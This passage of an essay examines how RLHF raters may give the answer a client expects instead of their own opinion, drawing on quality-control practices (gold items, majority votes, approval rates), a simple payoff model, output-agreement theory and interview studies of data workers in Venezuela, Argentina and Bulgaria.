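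Researchers don't always know their own judgment, which makes it harder for raters to extend it to new cases. Glaese and colleagues print an edited Slack discussion in which four of them assess a chat between Sparrow and a user who wants help finding a boyfriend. One says that Sparrow assumed the user was female, then withdraws the objection after a colleague corrects it. Another then notices a different problem, that Sparrow seems to imply it has a gender. The correct answer for a rater predicting "the researchers' view" would have changed during the discussion. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the company's researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

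### Personal opinions and target behaviours

The instructions for Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, ask raters for their opinions and include the words "Personal Opinion Only". Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that the dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people labeled each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so other researchers can calculate how opinions were split. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of cases.

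In Coyne's terms, these labels are evidence about communities. They don't give the raters authority, since Meta has not committed to building what the raters prefer. Balancing a sample by age, gender and ethnicity also doesn't guarantee that it matches a country's religious or political views, which probably matter more for many moral questions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that asking for honest opinions isn't enough. In a survey, 15,000 people in the same five countries chose among four chatbot replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the replies to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or individual autonomy. They then had 21 language models answer the same requests. The models' English replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

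This is a problem because developers usually ask raters to choose between replies that models have written. Suppose a bereaved user asks for support and a rater thinks the best reply would draw on the user's faith. If all the replies are secular, the rater can only pick the least bad one. The label is sincere, but it doesn't record what the rater most wanted. In sets of four replies sampled in the usual way, only 15% on average contained one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers prompted a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this approach to build Community Alignment.

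In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors score ChatGPT's replies against behaviours that OpenAI has chosen. Internal documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as a person. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a summary of Cox's reporting, lists sycophancy, a patronizing tone, emojis and too much "AI-speak" among the things reviewers look for. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it mustn't begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to", and reviewers should mark down a reply that does, even if they like it.

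This is extension, and the choice makes sense because most of these behaviours concern the style of OpenAI's own product. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts, and OpenAI reviews safety separately, which resembles Coyne's advice to split rating into separate tasks. But according to a second-hand report in Tom's Hardware, one reviewer said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If this single account is accurate, reviewers can't always apply the written standard, because two parts of it may require different scores. They then have to guess which part OpenAI currently cares about and give the score they think it expects.

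### When predicting the client is the job

Project Lily illustrates an objection to the worry about raters who predict the client's preferred answer. If OpenAI wants fewer emojis, a contractor who correctly predicts that OpenAI would dislike a reply full of them is doing the work that OpenAI pays for, which doesn't include giving a personal opinion of emojis. On the extension model, the expected answer is the correct answer as long as the rater has understood the client, and a rater who insists on a personal opinion is doing the job badly.

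This objection is right for much of the work. Coyne gives two reasons a company may want extension. First, the company has a stake in how its product talks to people, partly because its reputation is involved, and this matters most for style and helpfulness. Second, extension keeps responsibility with the company, which can't claim that the raters made the decision. He acknowledges that extension can be elitist or paternalistic, because a few designers decide for everybody. But a company that says openly "we want our chatbot to leave family decisions to the user", and pays raters to apply that rule, isn't deceiving anyone, and people who dislike the rule know to blame the company.

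Raters can predict the client's preferred answer only if the client has a reasonably settled view and the raters have a way to learn it. A sentence or two of instruction probably isn't enough, judging by the control group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Examples and answers to questions can help, as they probably did in the InstructGPT and Sparrow projects. If a vendor's checker has habits that the client doesn't share, raters may learn those habits and apply the checker's judgment instead of the client's.

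Prediction also fails if the client wants to learn something from the raters. Suppose a company hires people in India to find out whether a reply would offend Indian users. A rater who enters what an American researcher would probably say only tells the company what it already believed. If 20 raters do this, the company may take their agreement as strong confirmation, when it has only collected 20 estimates of its own opinion. The company can't avoid this problem by saying that it only wanted its own standard applied, because its preferences were nested, in Coyne's sense, and its standard was to respect what Indian users find offensive.

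Labels that are right for one purpose can also be misleading for another. Imagine that a company wants its chatbot to favour candour and trains 20 raters accordingly. On the cancer item, 18 of them choose reply A, which advises telling the mother. The company can reasonably train a reward model on these labels, because they are what it asked for. If it later publishes them as a dataset of human values, or announces that 90% of people prefer candour, the claim is false. The labels would not show how divided people were in the Jeddah survey.

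Labels that reflect a company's instructions could come to be described as "human preferences" without the company lying. One team might collect the labels for a product, and another might reuse them years later without the original instructions. If the dataset records only the prompt, the replies and the winner, later users have to guess whose judgment the labels reflect, and they may be tempted to assume it was people's in general. The InstructGPT paper reduced this risk by stating whose preferences the researchers had used and how they had chosen the raters.

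Misattribution is most serious when a company uses the labels to claim public consent. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He thinks that there is a fact about who won but that the decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so he recommends the authority model. Raters who predict the company's preference can't make that decision democratically legitimate, however many there are. Even sincere raters could do so only if they represented the public and the company had agreed to follow their decision. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or Meta agreed to this in any of these projects.

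## How quality control makes the expected answer pay

A client who asks raters for their own opinions still needs to know which raters read the texts and which clicked at random. On questions of fact, the client can find out by counting wrong answers, and vendors' checks work the same way. Clients also use these checks for moral labels, where an answer marked wrong may come from a careful rater who disagrees.

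Suppose such a rater gets the cancer example with only two buttons, A for the reply that advises telling the mother and B for the reply that advises hiding the diagnosis for now. The rater prefers B.

### Gold items and entry tests

The vendor Appen calls its gold items "test questions". According to Appen's *Quality Management*, a guide for clients, the client writes these items and sets the correct answers. Raters first take a quiz of only gold items. Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that raters who fail get no pay and can never work on that job. Those who pass label pages of 5 to 10 items, each with one gold item that they can't identify. If their accuracy falls below the client's minimum, Appen removes them from the job, leaves their labels out of the results and has other raters replace them.

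On a contested moral item, the correct answer is therefore whatever the author of the key believes. If the key is A, a rater who prefers B is marked wrong, however carefully they read both replies. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells clients to explain the answer to every gold item, and raters see the explanation when they miss one. An explanation that a high doorstep counts as a barrier teaches raters a rule that the client wants them to apply. But when raters are supposed to give their own opinion, an explanation that the mother has a right to know teaches them which opinion will be marked correct.

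Appen offers some protection. A client can accept several answers to a subjective item, and Appen automatically pauses a job if too many raters miss gold items and contest them. But the client has to notice that an item is subjective, and if few raters share an unusual view, their objections may not be enough to trigger a pause.

A rater can lose access to a project after very few mistakes. In one example from the vendor Toloka, raters can't continue if fewer than 75% of their answers to gold items are correct. Toloka first calculates this score after 7 gold items and bases it on the latest 10, so a rater who missed 2 of the first 7 would score 71% and lose access.

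Gold items do less damage if nobody could reasonably dispute the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend such items in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, because a question that splits people evenly can't show whether a rater was thinking or guessing. They suggest using the pairs of replies for which a reward model predicts a preference with the most confidence. In an experiment with 90 raters on the crowdwork site Prolific, they compared these gold items with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". Results on the gold items better predicted a rater's accuracy on the rest of the work. Accuracy here meant agreement with existing preference labels, though, so a careful rater with unusual tastes would have looked careless.

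Liu and colleagues also want gold items to resemble the ordinary ones. On a moral task, it is hard to find items that do this and also have certain answers. When most items are contested, clear-cut gold items stand out, and a set of gold items that blends in will include some contested ones.

Some clients test for agreement with their own standard before they hire anyone. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a dataset of harm labels for AI replies, whose raters had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers to be hired. Of about 200 candidates, 70 got the job. The guidelines list "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" under violence and incitement, and they call for neutral replies on politics. A rater who sees nothing harmful in a peaceful protest would have to set that view aside. The researchers openly wanted raters to follow their standard, so this is a legitimate prescriptive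 design, but the labels don't show what the 70 raters themselves considered harmful.

### Majority votes and reviewers

Clients who can't keep writing gold items can compare raters with one another. In an example from Toloka's *How to check Tolokers*, five people do the same task, and if three or more choose the same answer, Toloka assumes it is correct. The client can then use each rater's percentage of matches to set a skill level, control access to tasks and decide rewards. One of Toloka's sample rules rejects all of a rater's submissions if they have given at least ten answers and fewer than 60% match the majority.

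This makes the correct answer to a contested item depend on which raters happen to see it. Suppose 60% of all raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone answers honestly. B still wins in about 32% of random groups of five. A rater who prefers A will be on the winning side in about 82% of groups, compared with 52% for a rater who prefers B. If every item split raters this way, a rater who always held the less common preference would have about a 56% chance of falling below the 60% mark on the first ten answers, compared with about 2% for a rater who always held the more common one.

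A client can also use a majority vote only to combine labels, without penalizing workers who disagree with the majority. For *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos, three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each video was harmful, and the researchers kept the majority's answer. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 (like Fleiss' kappa, this measure corrects for chance). The researchers believed that taking the majority partly made up for variation between individuals. That is reasonable if the variation came from carelessness, but if the workers disagreed about what counts as harm, the majority label hides that disagreement.

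When a senior rater or a member of the vendor's staff reviews the work, the reviewer's interpretation of the instructions becomes the correct answer. In its help page for raters, *Will my Accuracy Score be affected*, Kaya Tasks promises that its reviewers won't count a mistake where the client's instructions are unclear or inaccurate. The policy is fair, but it protects a dissenting rater only if the reviewer notices the ambiguity, and a reviewer who is certain that a "harmless" reply must tell the mother the truth wouldn't notice any. On Toloka, a poor record in manual review can lower a rater's skill score or block access to later tasks.

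In the *BeaverTails* project, the vendor's staff reviewed every batch against the researchers' standards. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. In the first two weeks, raters and researchers disagreed about matters such as how an AI assistant should discuss marijuana legalization or gun control, and much of the ranking data was unusable. After the researchers replaced the general question of harmlessness with 14 specific categories of harm, agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%. The new questions were probably clearer, but the raters also had more time to learn what the researchers wanted.

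*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a very similar process and acknowledges that demanding complete agreement could add the research team's biases to the data. At least two researchers had to approve rejecting a batch. This rule guards against one reviewer's eccentric opinion, but not against an opinion the whole team shares.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, say the industry relies heavily on expert review, but argue that it works poorly for preferences because raters can legitimately differ. In their mathematical model, a rater either considers an item carefully or flips a coin. This leaves out the rater who carefully predicts the expert's answer, whom expert review would probably rank among the best on the team.

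### Approval rates

A rater whose answers don't match what one client expects can also lose work with other clients. On Mechanical Turk, clients approved or rejected each submission, and other clients could then refuse workers whose share of approved submissions was too low. On a contested item, an answer counted as correct if the client was willing to approve it. The platform shut down on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), but many existing datasets came from it, and clients elsewhere still use approval rates.

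The thresholds can be very high. *MetaHarm* required an approval rate above 95%. *Beyond Screenshots* (2026), a study of animations in user interfaces, accepted only Prolific workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 100% approval rate. Taken literally, this rule would exclude someone with a single rejection among thousands of tasks.

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and reviewed their posts on Reddit. Workers who had a task rejected lost the pay for it and could lose access to future tasks. The median respondent thought a minimum approval rate of 98% was reasonable, but forum users objected to 99%, partly because it is hard on newcomers. A single rejection lowers the approval rate to 98% for a worker with 50 tasks, but barely changes it for a worker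 with 5,000. Respondents were also frustrated by unexplained rejections. A rater who receives one can't tell whether the client objected to the opinion or to the effort.

Rejections may have been less of a threat than this suggests. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) reports that approval rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97% whatever the quality of the work. Many clients never rejected anything, to avoid dealing with complaints. Rare rejections make any one item less risky for the rater, but they also let clients set approval-rate thresholds so high that each rejection does the rater more harm.

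### When switching pays

A simple model shows when a rater gains by entering the expected answer. Take an item with two possible answers and let

- q be the probability, in the rater's opinion, that the checker holds the opposite view,
- c be the chance that someone checks the item,
- L be the rater's loss if the checker marks the answer wrong, and
- h be the rater's own cost of misreporting, such as the discomfort of lying.

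If the rater enters their own judgment, the expected loss is cqL. If they switch to the other answer, the checker will mark it wrong only if the checker shared the rater's view all along. The expected loss is then c(1 − q)L, plus h. Switching pays when

cqL > c(1 − q)L + h,

which simplifies to

cL(2q − 1) > h.

Suppose c is 0.1, which is realistic because Appen hides one gold item on each page of 5 to 10, and the *BeaverTails* researchers sampled at least a tenth of each batch. Let L be $20, as it would be if one more mistake raised the chance of losing $1,000 worth of work by two percentage points. If the rater is 80% sure that the checker prefers A, switching from B to A saves an average of 0.1 × $20 × (0.8 − 0.2), or $1.20 per item. The rater does better by switching unless misreporting feels worse than losing $1.20.

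| Situation | c | L | q | Gain from switching, before h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.10 | $20 | 0.8 | $1.20 |
| The rater is less sure of the checker's view | 0.10 | $20 | 0.6 | $0.40 |
| Checks are rarer | 0.02 | $20 | 0.8 | $0.24 |
| A mistake costs less | 0.10 | $2 | 0.8 | $0.12 |
| The rater expects the checker to agree | 0.10 | $20 | 0.2 | −$1.20 |

Raters have a reason to change an answer only if they expect the checker to disagree with it. So when raters share a guess about which answer the client prefers, their changes push the labels in one direction.

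The formula doesn't include the instruction. Suppose the client replaces "Which reply best fits our policy?" with "Which reply do you prefer?" but keeps the gold items and the accuracy threshold. Then c and L stay the same, and if the rater still thinks there is an 80% chance that the checker prefers A, switching to A still saves $1.20.

The new wording can help only by changing q or h. It might lower the chance of a mismatch by persuading the rater that the checker has no fixed view, or that the key now accepts both answers. It might also raise h, because entering A would now be a lie about the rater's own preference rather than a guess about policy. A rater whose h rose from $0.50 to $1.50 would go back to answering B. But a rater who has already lost points for a sincere opinion has good reason to doubt the new wording. Some data workers have also reported explicit threats in their instructions.

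A client who gave a prescriptive instruction wants raters to switch, as long as the checker applies the written standard correctly.

The model leaves several things out. It assumes raters care only about average losses, but a rater who depends on the job might give up more than $1.20 to avoid a small risk of losing it. It also treats q as known, but a rater has to estimate it from explanations, corrections and guesses about the client, and may get it wrong. If the checker agrees with the rater, switching creates the mismatch the rater was trying to avoid. On a five-point scale, the rater could also compromise by moving from a 4 to a 3. The formula shows only when switching would pay, and measuring how often raters switch requires other evidence.

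### Output agreement and common knowledge

Some payment rules have no answer key. Under output agreement, raters earn more when their answers match. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) describes two versions for tasks with two possible answers. In the peer version, a rater receives a bonus for matching one other rater chosen at random. In the group version, the rater has to match the majority of the others, and either answer counts if the others are tied.

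Liu and Chen show that honesty can be an equilibrium under both rules, meaning no rater can earn more by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that each rater is more likely than not to have the correct answer. That assumption suits their example of deciding whether a picture of cells shows cancer, but not a moral question on which some raters know they are in the minority.

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everybody knows it. If the others are honest, a rater who prefers B has a 40% chance of matching a random colleague by answering B and a 60% chance by answering A. With a $1 bonus, switching to A is worth 20 cents. The formula in the previous section gives the same result with c = 1, L = $1 and q = 0.6. In the group version with four colleagues, the chances are 52% for B and 82% for A, so switching is worth about 30 cents. The gain increases with the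 size of the group, because the majority in a large group is easier to predict.

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014), Waggoner and Chen asked what output agreement makes people reveal. One of their examples is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock might type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

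They prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that follows from their common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Common knowledge is much less than everything the players know, and it can be less than what they both know.

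Waggoner and Chen illustrate the problem with abstract symbols, but the same probabilities apply to two raters who label posts as harmful or acceptable. Suppose a post is harmful if it contains a slur. Rater 1 recognises every slur but can't tell which ones rater 2 knows. Each rater earns $1 if their labels match.

| Post | Probability | Rater 1 sees | Rater 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slur | 40% | No slur | No slur |
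| A slur that only rater 1 knows | 35% | A slur | No slur |
| A slur that both know | 25% | A slur | A slur |

Suppose rater 2 starts out honest. When rater 2 sees no slur, the chance that the post really has none is 40/75, or 53%, so they enter "acceptable". When they see a slur, they enter "harmful".

Rater 1 now sees a slur and has to guess what rater 2 will enter. There is a 58% chance (35/60) that rater 2 doesn't recognise it, so rater 1 is more likely to match by entering "acceptable". Rater 1 also enters "acceptable" when they see no slur, so they always enter it. Rater 2 can work this out and will do the same. Both therefore label every post "acceptable", including posts in which both recognise the slur, although 60% of all posts are harmful.

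Even when both raters recognise the slur, rater 1 doesn't know that rater 2 does, so the slur isn't common knowledge. In this example, the only common knowledge is that 60% of posts are harmful. In the equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen's theorem guarantees, both raters label every post "harmful", which earns them the same $1 per post. Under either strategy, the labels provide no information about any particular post.

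The raters' reasoning sometimes leads to a better result. Waggoner and Chen show that when raters estimate an average, such as the number of cells in an image, a suitable payment rule leads them to the answer based on common knowledge. This guarantee doesn't hold when raters have to choose the most likely category, as they do for most moral labels.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no other payment rule can guarantee more than output agreement does, if nobody can verify the answers and the designer assumes nothing about what the raters know. If one rater notices something that the others can't, the client can't tell from the others' answers whether that rater reported it correctly. Some rules, including the Bayesian truth serum, can elicit more information by making assumptions about what the raters know. But practically all such rules also have equilibria in which raters give answers that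 don't depend on the item.

These theorems make the strong assumptions that the two raters answer separately, agree on the initial probabilities, know what the other can notice, and care only about the payment, so h is zero. Few real raters know this much about their colleagues or would follow the reasoning to its end, and some would be honest anyway. The theorems also concern what raters know, while a rater who would hide the mother's diagnosis may know as much as one who would tell her. The main lesson probably still applies to values, since a rater paid for matching has to consider what the other person will enter, and a sincere judgment that the other person doesn't share earns nothing.

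### Honest raters who fail the checks

Quality control can change the labels even if every rater answers honestly, because it determines which raters stay on the job. This selection effect is separate from strategy, where raters switch their answers to avoid a penalty.

Suppose 60% of the candidates for a job hold the majority view on moral questions and 40% dissent. To pass the entry test, they must match the client's key, which follows the majority view, on at least 8 of 10 gold items. Toloka's example rule has the same effect once a rater has answered ten items, since 7 out of 10 is below 75%. Everyone answers honestly but makes a mistake on one item in ten, so candidates who hold the majority view match each gold item with probability 0.9. Dissenters disagree with the key on a quarter of the gold items and match those only by mistake, so their probability of a match is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25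 × 0.1, or 0.7.

The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of 8, 9 and 10 matches:

- For the majority view, 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930
- For dissenters, 0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028 = 0.383

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 558 of the 600 who hold the majority view pass, but only 153 of the 400 dissenters do. This changes the pool from 60/40 to roughly 78/22, and repeating the test with ten new items changes it to about 90/10. All the remaining raters are sincere, and a client who surveyed them would find strong support for the majority view.

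The contested gold items cause all of this. If the client left them out, both groups would match the key with probability 0.9, about 93% of each group would pass, and the pool would stay at 60/40. The test also gives dissenters a reason to answer strategically, because one who learned to predict the key as well as everyone else could raise their chance of passing from 38% to 93%.

There is evidence that real filters remove honest dissenters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of scoring raters by their labels. It used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. In one, 123 raters judged 350 items for AI safety, and 19 of the raters were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their job, and 40 of them were spammers.

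On the safety data, two of the methods identified spammers slightly better than the baseline of removing nobody, and they did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. On the survey data, no method ever beat this baseline. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters, because beyond that point all the methods moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters.

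These filters fail partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who always chose the most common answer, the two methods based on agreement failed to catch them. Someone who clicks "safe" on everything can therefore get a better score than a careful rater who often disagrees. The study covers only two datasets, and the earlier researchers may have misclassified some of the spammers, so the 5% figure is only a rough guide.

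Filters that don't measure agreement with other raters can also change moral labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed raters whose answers were highly inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters may well have improved the data, but the result shows how much a label can depend on which raters remain, even if nobody changes an answer.

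A client who sees only the final labels can't easily tell selection, where dissenting raters are removed, from strategy, where they switch to the expected answer. A 78% share for reply A could come from a filtered pool of honest raters, or from an unfiltered 60/40 pool in which nearly half of the dissenters have switched. Each rater's record would help to separate the two. If raters who used to choose B begin to choose A after a correction, they have changed their answers, though they may also have changed their minds. If the raters who chose B are gone, the cause is selection. Checking this requires the removed raters' labels, which are often missing. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that had several raters' answers to each question and still included the responses of known spammers.

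## What data workers say they do

Quality control gives raters a reason to enter the expected answer, but a finished dataset can't show whether they did. The raters may know, and several researchers have interviewed them, usually calling them data workers, a broader term that includes people who take photos for a dataset or outline objects in images.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) is among the most detailed of these studies. ("Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the whole arrangement of texts, habits and tools through which power works.) Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires, Argentina. They collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, 41 with workers and the rest with managers and with engineers who order labels. They also signed up for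 the platforms and did some of the tasks themselves.

### Labels that the client marks wrong

One of the workers, Gonzalo, labeled social media posts as hateful or not on a platform that the researchers call Workerhub. He said that the posts weren't as simple as the examples in the instructions and that he had to interpret the context. He also said that the client would mark his work wrong if he labeled a post hateful and the client disagreed. He gave the example "kick the latinos out", which he said the client wouldn't consider hateful but a Latino would.

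So Gonzalo knew that his opinion differed from the expected answer. The published quotation doesn't include which one he entered, so it shows that a rater can notice the conflict and the penalty, but not that he changed his label.

The task was prescriptive, and a client may define hate speech narrowly if it writes the definition down. But another hate speech task in the study defined it broadly to cover "discrimination, disparagement, negativity, or violence" against a group because of a protected attribute, such as race. By that definition, Gonzalo's reading looks correct. If his own task had a similar definition, following it wouldn't have protected him, and he would have needed to predict how the checker would read it.

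Miceli and Posada found a related problem in a Workerhub task about whether images were racist. One image showed cartoon figures wearing kippahs inside an oven, with a joking caption. The researchers considered it clearly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count such content as racist, and workers had no way to send the client feedback. Anyone who followed the instruction therefore labeled the image "not racist", which looks like their own opinion, though they may have found the image repulsive.

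Another document comes closer to a descriptive instruction. It begins, "We value your individual opinion and review each result", and ends with the warning that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid".

These two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The client may have meant to ban only people who clicked without looking, and the document advises tired raters to stop and come back refreshed. It also requires consistent judgments, which a reviewer can check without disagreeing with anyone's opinion. But it doesn't explain how the reviewer would tell a careless answer from an unusual one.

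Miceli and Posada interpret such warnings more harshly, arguing that an "accurate" response is whatever the client believes to be true and that everything else counts as inaccurate. This is their interpretation of the documents, and they don't report how this particular client reviewed the results. But uncertainty alone may lead a rater to give a safer, more ordinary answer, since an honest but odd opinion might count as low quality.

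### Bans and workers' guides

These workers could lose a lot if they were banned. The Venezuelan workers earned $15 to $60 a week, about $20 on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their account, around $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, has diabetes, pays for her own insulin and had no other source of income. The platforms also set minimum payouts of $5 to $12, so a worker who was banned just before reaching the minimum lost the money.

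The bans often came without an explanation. Juan, who worked for Workerhub, lost access to his account despite a high accuracy score. He opened another account, worked for a week, and lost that one too without being paid. He didn't ask why in the platform's chat channel because he believed asking would get him banned. Rodolfo, who worked for the platform Tasksource, said it could expel people who had followed the instructions thoroughly.

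In the payoff model, losses this large make switching worthwhile even when checks are rare. But a rater also needs to know which answer to switch to, and can't learn that from an unexplained ban. Workers looked for this information in their own groups on Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord.

Members of these groups write guides to particular tasks, partly because two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used faulty automatic translations. The guides translate the categories, definitions and examples into Spanish, explain when to apply them, and give advice on keeping a high accuracy score. In the introduction to a guide for a hate speech task called "No Hatred", the writer promises both the tips they consider most important for avoiding a ban and the information needed to understand the task.

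The platforms used gold items and majority votes, and showed workers some items twice to catch inconsistent answers. Miceli and Posada inferred the use of majority votes from interviews and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk. They report that many workers' groups provide guides so that workers don't diverge from the majority. This is the most direct evidence in the study that raters work together to give the expected answer.

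If most of the raters who label a post have read the same guide, the platform could mark the others wrong for disagreeing with one person's interpretation of what the client wants. Whether this harms the labels depends on the guide's contents. A guide that accurately translates a written standard should improve prescriptive labels, but one that lists answers that have not been penalized so far would spread a guess about the client's preferences. Miceli and Posada quote the introduction to the "No Hatred" guide but not its advice on specific posts, so it is hard to tell which kind it was.

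The study also can't show how many workers use such guides. The researchers recruited participants through the same online groups and then asked them to suggest others, so everyone they interviewed from the platforms had a connection to a group. Workers without such a connection may rely on guides much less, or never see them.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, call this behaviour "performative alignment". They write that the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wants. Their review covers 346 papers, which may make the claim sound better established than it is. They cite three studies for it and don't estimate how common the behaviour is. Posada also co-wrote the review.

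### How annotation firms settle unclear cases

The Buenos Aires firm, which Miceli and Posada call Alamo, employed its workers on regular salaries and gave them managers to talk to. Its written instructions contained no threats. Workers learned the client's wishes from briefings and reviews, and managers constantly encouraged them to think about "what the client might want and what would bring more value to them". At the start of a project, the team met to make sure everyone thought about the material in the same way.

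In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe what happens when a label is in doubt. They spent several weeks at two firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, Bulgaria. They held 24 interviews, including some with managers of similar firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a computer vision company in Berlin. Nati, a quality analyst, and Eva, the founder of the Sofia firm, appear in both studies, and some of their quotations are identical, so the second study only partly confirms the first.

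At the Buenos Aires firm, an annotator with a question went to a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't answer it, the question went to the team leader, then to the quality department, and then to the client's contact person, whose answer was final. At both firms, workers were more likely to pass questions up such a chain than to settle them with one another.

In one project, a large company was testing several annotation firms before choosing one. It asked them to count and classify the vehicles in video footage of a gas station, using categories the firms chose themselves. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and Nati sat down with the first hour of video. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they went along. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a category. They also worried about what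 the client expected, although the client had left the choice to them. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," Nati told the researchers.

The researchers conclude that the team's main question had become what the client would want, instead of what was in the footage. This seems right, but it is a weak example of suppressed opinion. Nobody at the firm had strong feelings about SUVs, as far as the study reports, and the best way to classify vehicles depends on what the counts are for. The team was also competing for a contract. Guessing the client's needs was a sensible way to do this job, much as it is for a contractor who applies a company's preferences about a chatbot's style.

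The Sofia firm also did more sensitive work, labeling faces in what looked like private phone photos for a facial recognition model. Annotators had to give each person a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnic labels, among them "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". Eva said that her team again asked the client when it was unsure, and usually obeyed because the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense.

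When asked what quality meant, people at both firms and the outside managers said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expects. An engineer at a German computer vision company gave the client's view in an interview for the later study: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." A moral disagreement would count as noise under that definition unless the guidelines asked for it.

### Deference without fear

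Most people in these firms didn't describe their deference as forced on them. Ali, who managed the face project, was surprised when the researchers asked how anyone could tell a person's age group or ethnicity from a photo. He said the instructions contained everything he needed and no annotator had asked him any questions. Others called the labels self-evident. At Alamo, most workers said they would follow the client when in doubt because the client knew what system it was building and how it planned to sell it.

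Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, remembered being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it. She described this as having "been wrong all along" rather than as giving in.

The payoff model assumes that a rater who switches is misreporting an opinion they still hold, so it doesn't fit somebody like Elisabeth. She had changed her mind, and her next label would have been sincere. But that label would still have repeated the client's view, so a client who wants independent evidence would be little better off. Promising that honest opinions carry no penalty would help a frightened rater but do little for Elisabeth, because she isn't hiding a different opinion.

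Her reasoning is sound when the client knows more. For example, a company that sells insurance software knows which scratches on a car matter to it. It is less clear why a client would know better than Gonzalo whether a post about expelling Latinos is hateful, unless the question is only whether the post violates the client's policy.

The workers may have been less content to defer than they seemed. Eva proposed the interviewees in Sofia, many of whom were refugees and migrants from the Middle East who spoke limited English, and the researchers acknowledge that some simplified their answers. Alamo deliberately hired people from poor neighbourhoods who were unlikely to find work elsewhere, and paid them the legal minimum of about $1.70 an hour, although the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed there were satisfied with the job compared with their previous ones. Miceli and her co-authors argue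 in both studies that people who depend on a client may come to find it natural that the client decides. Interviewers can't easily distinguish this from a considered belief that the client is right.

Workers who defer to the client still bring their own outlook to the labels. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labeled images by identity concepts, such as demographic categories or types of clothing. They found that workers' social and cultural positions influenced their decisions, and that unintended biases resulted when the client's instructions didn't address this influence. They also describe large gaps between workers' perspectives and clients' expectations.

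This fits with the Miceli studies better than it may seem to, because workers who try to imagine what the client wants still draw on their own background. Somebody in Caracas who guesses what an American company would call hateful has to rely on their own idea of Americans. The resulting labels could reflect the rater's background without reflecting the rater's opinion, and a client who saw labels vary between countries might mistake the variation for a difference in values.

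A worker's own judgment can also change on reflection. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to connect their judgments of fairness to their own social position. Some engaged deeply, while others found this uncomfortable or demanding and did less. Some workers' initial ratings differed from what they said after reflecting. So if a rater enters one label and later tells an interviewer something else, the client's influence is only one possible explanation.

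### Raters who work on chatbots

Miceli and her co-authors did their fieldwork before ChatGPT existed, and much of the work they saw involved images. Of the tasks they saw, the closest to chatbot rating were on the platform Clickrating, where workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions. These tasks were timed and rewarded fast answers, but workers could also leave comments.

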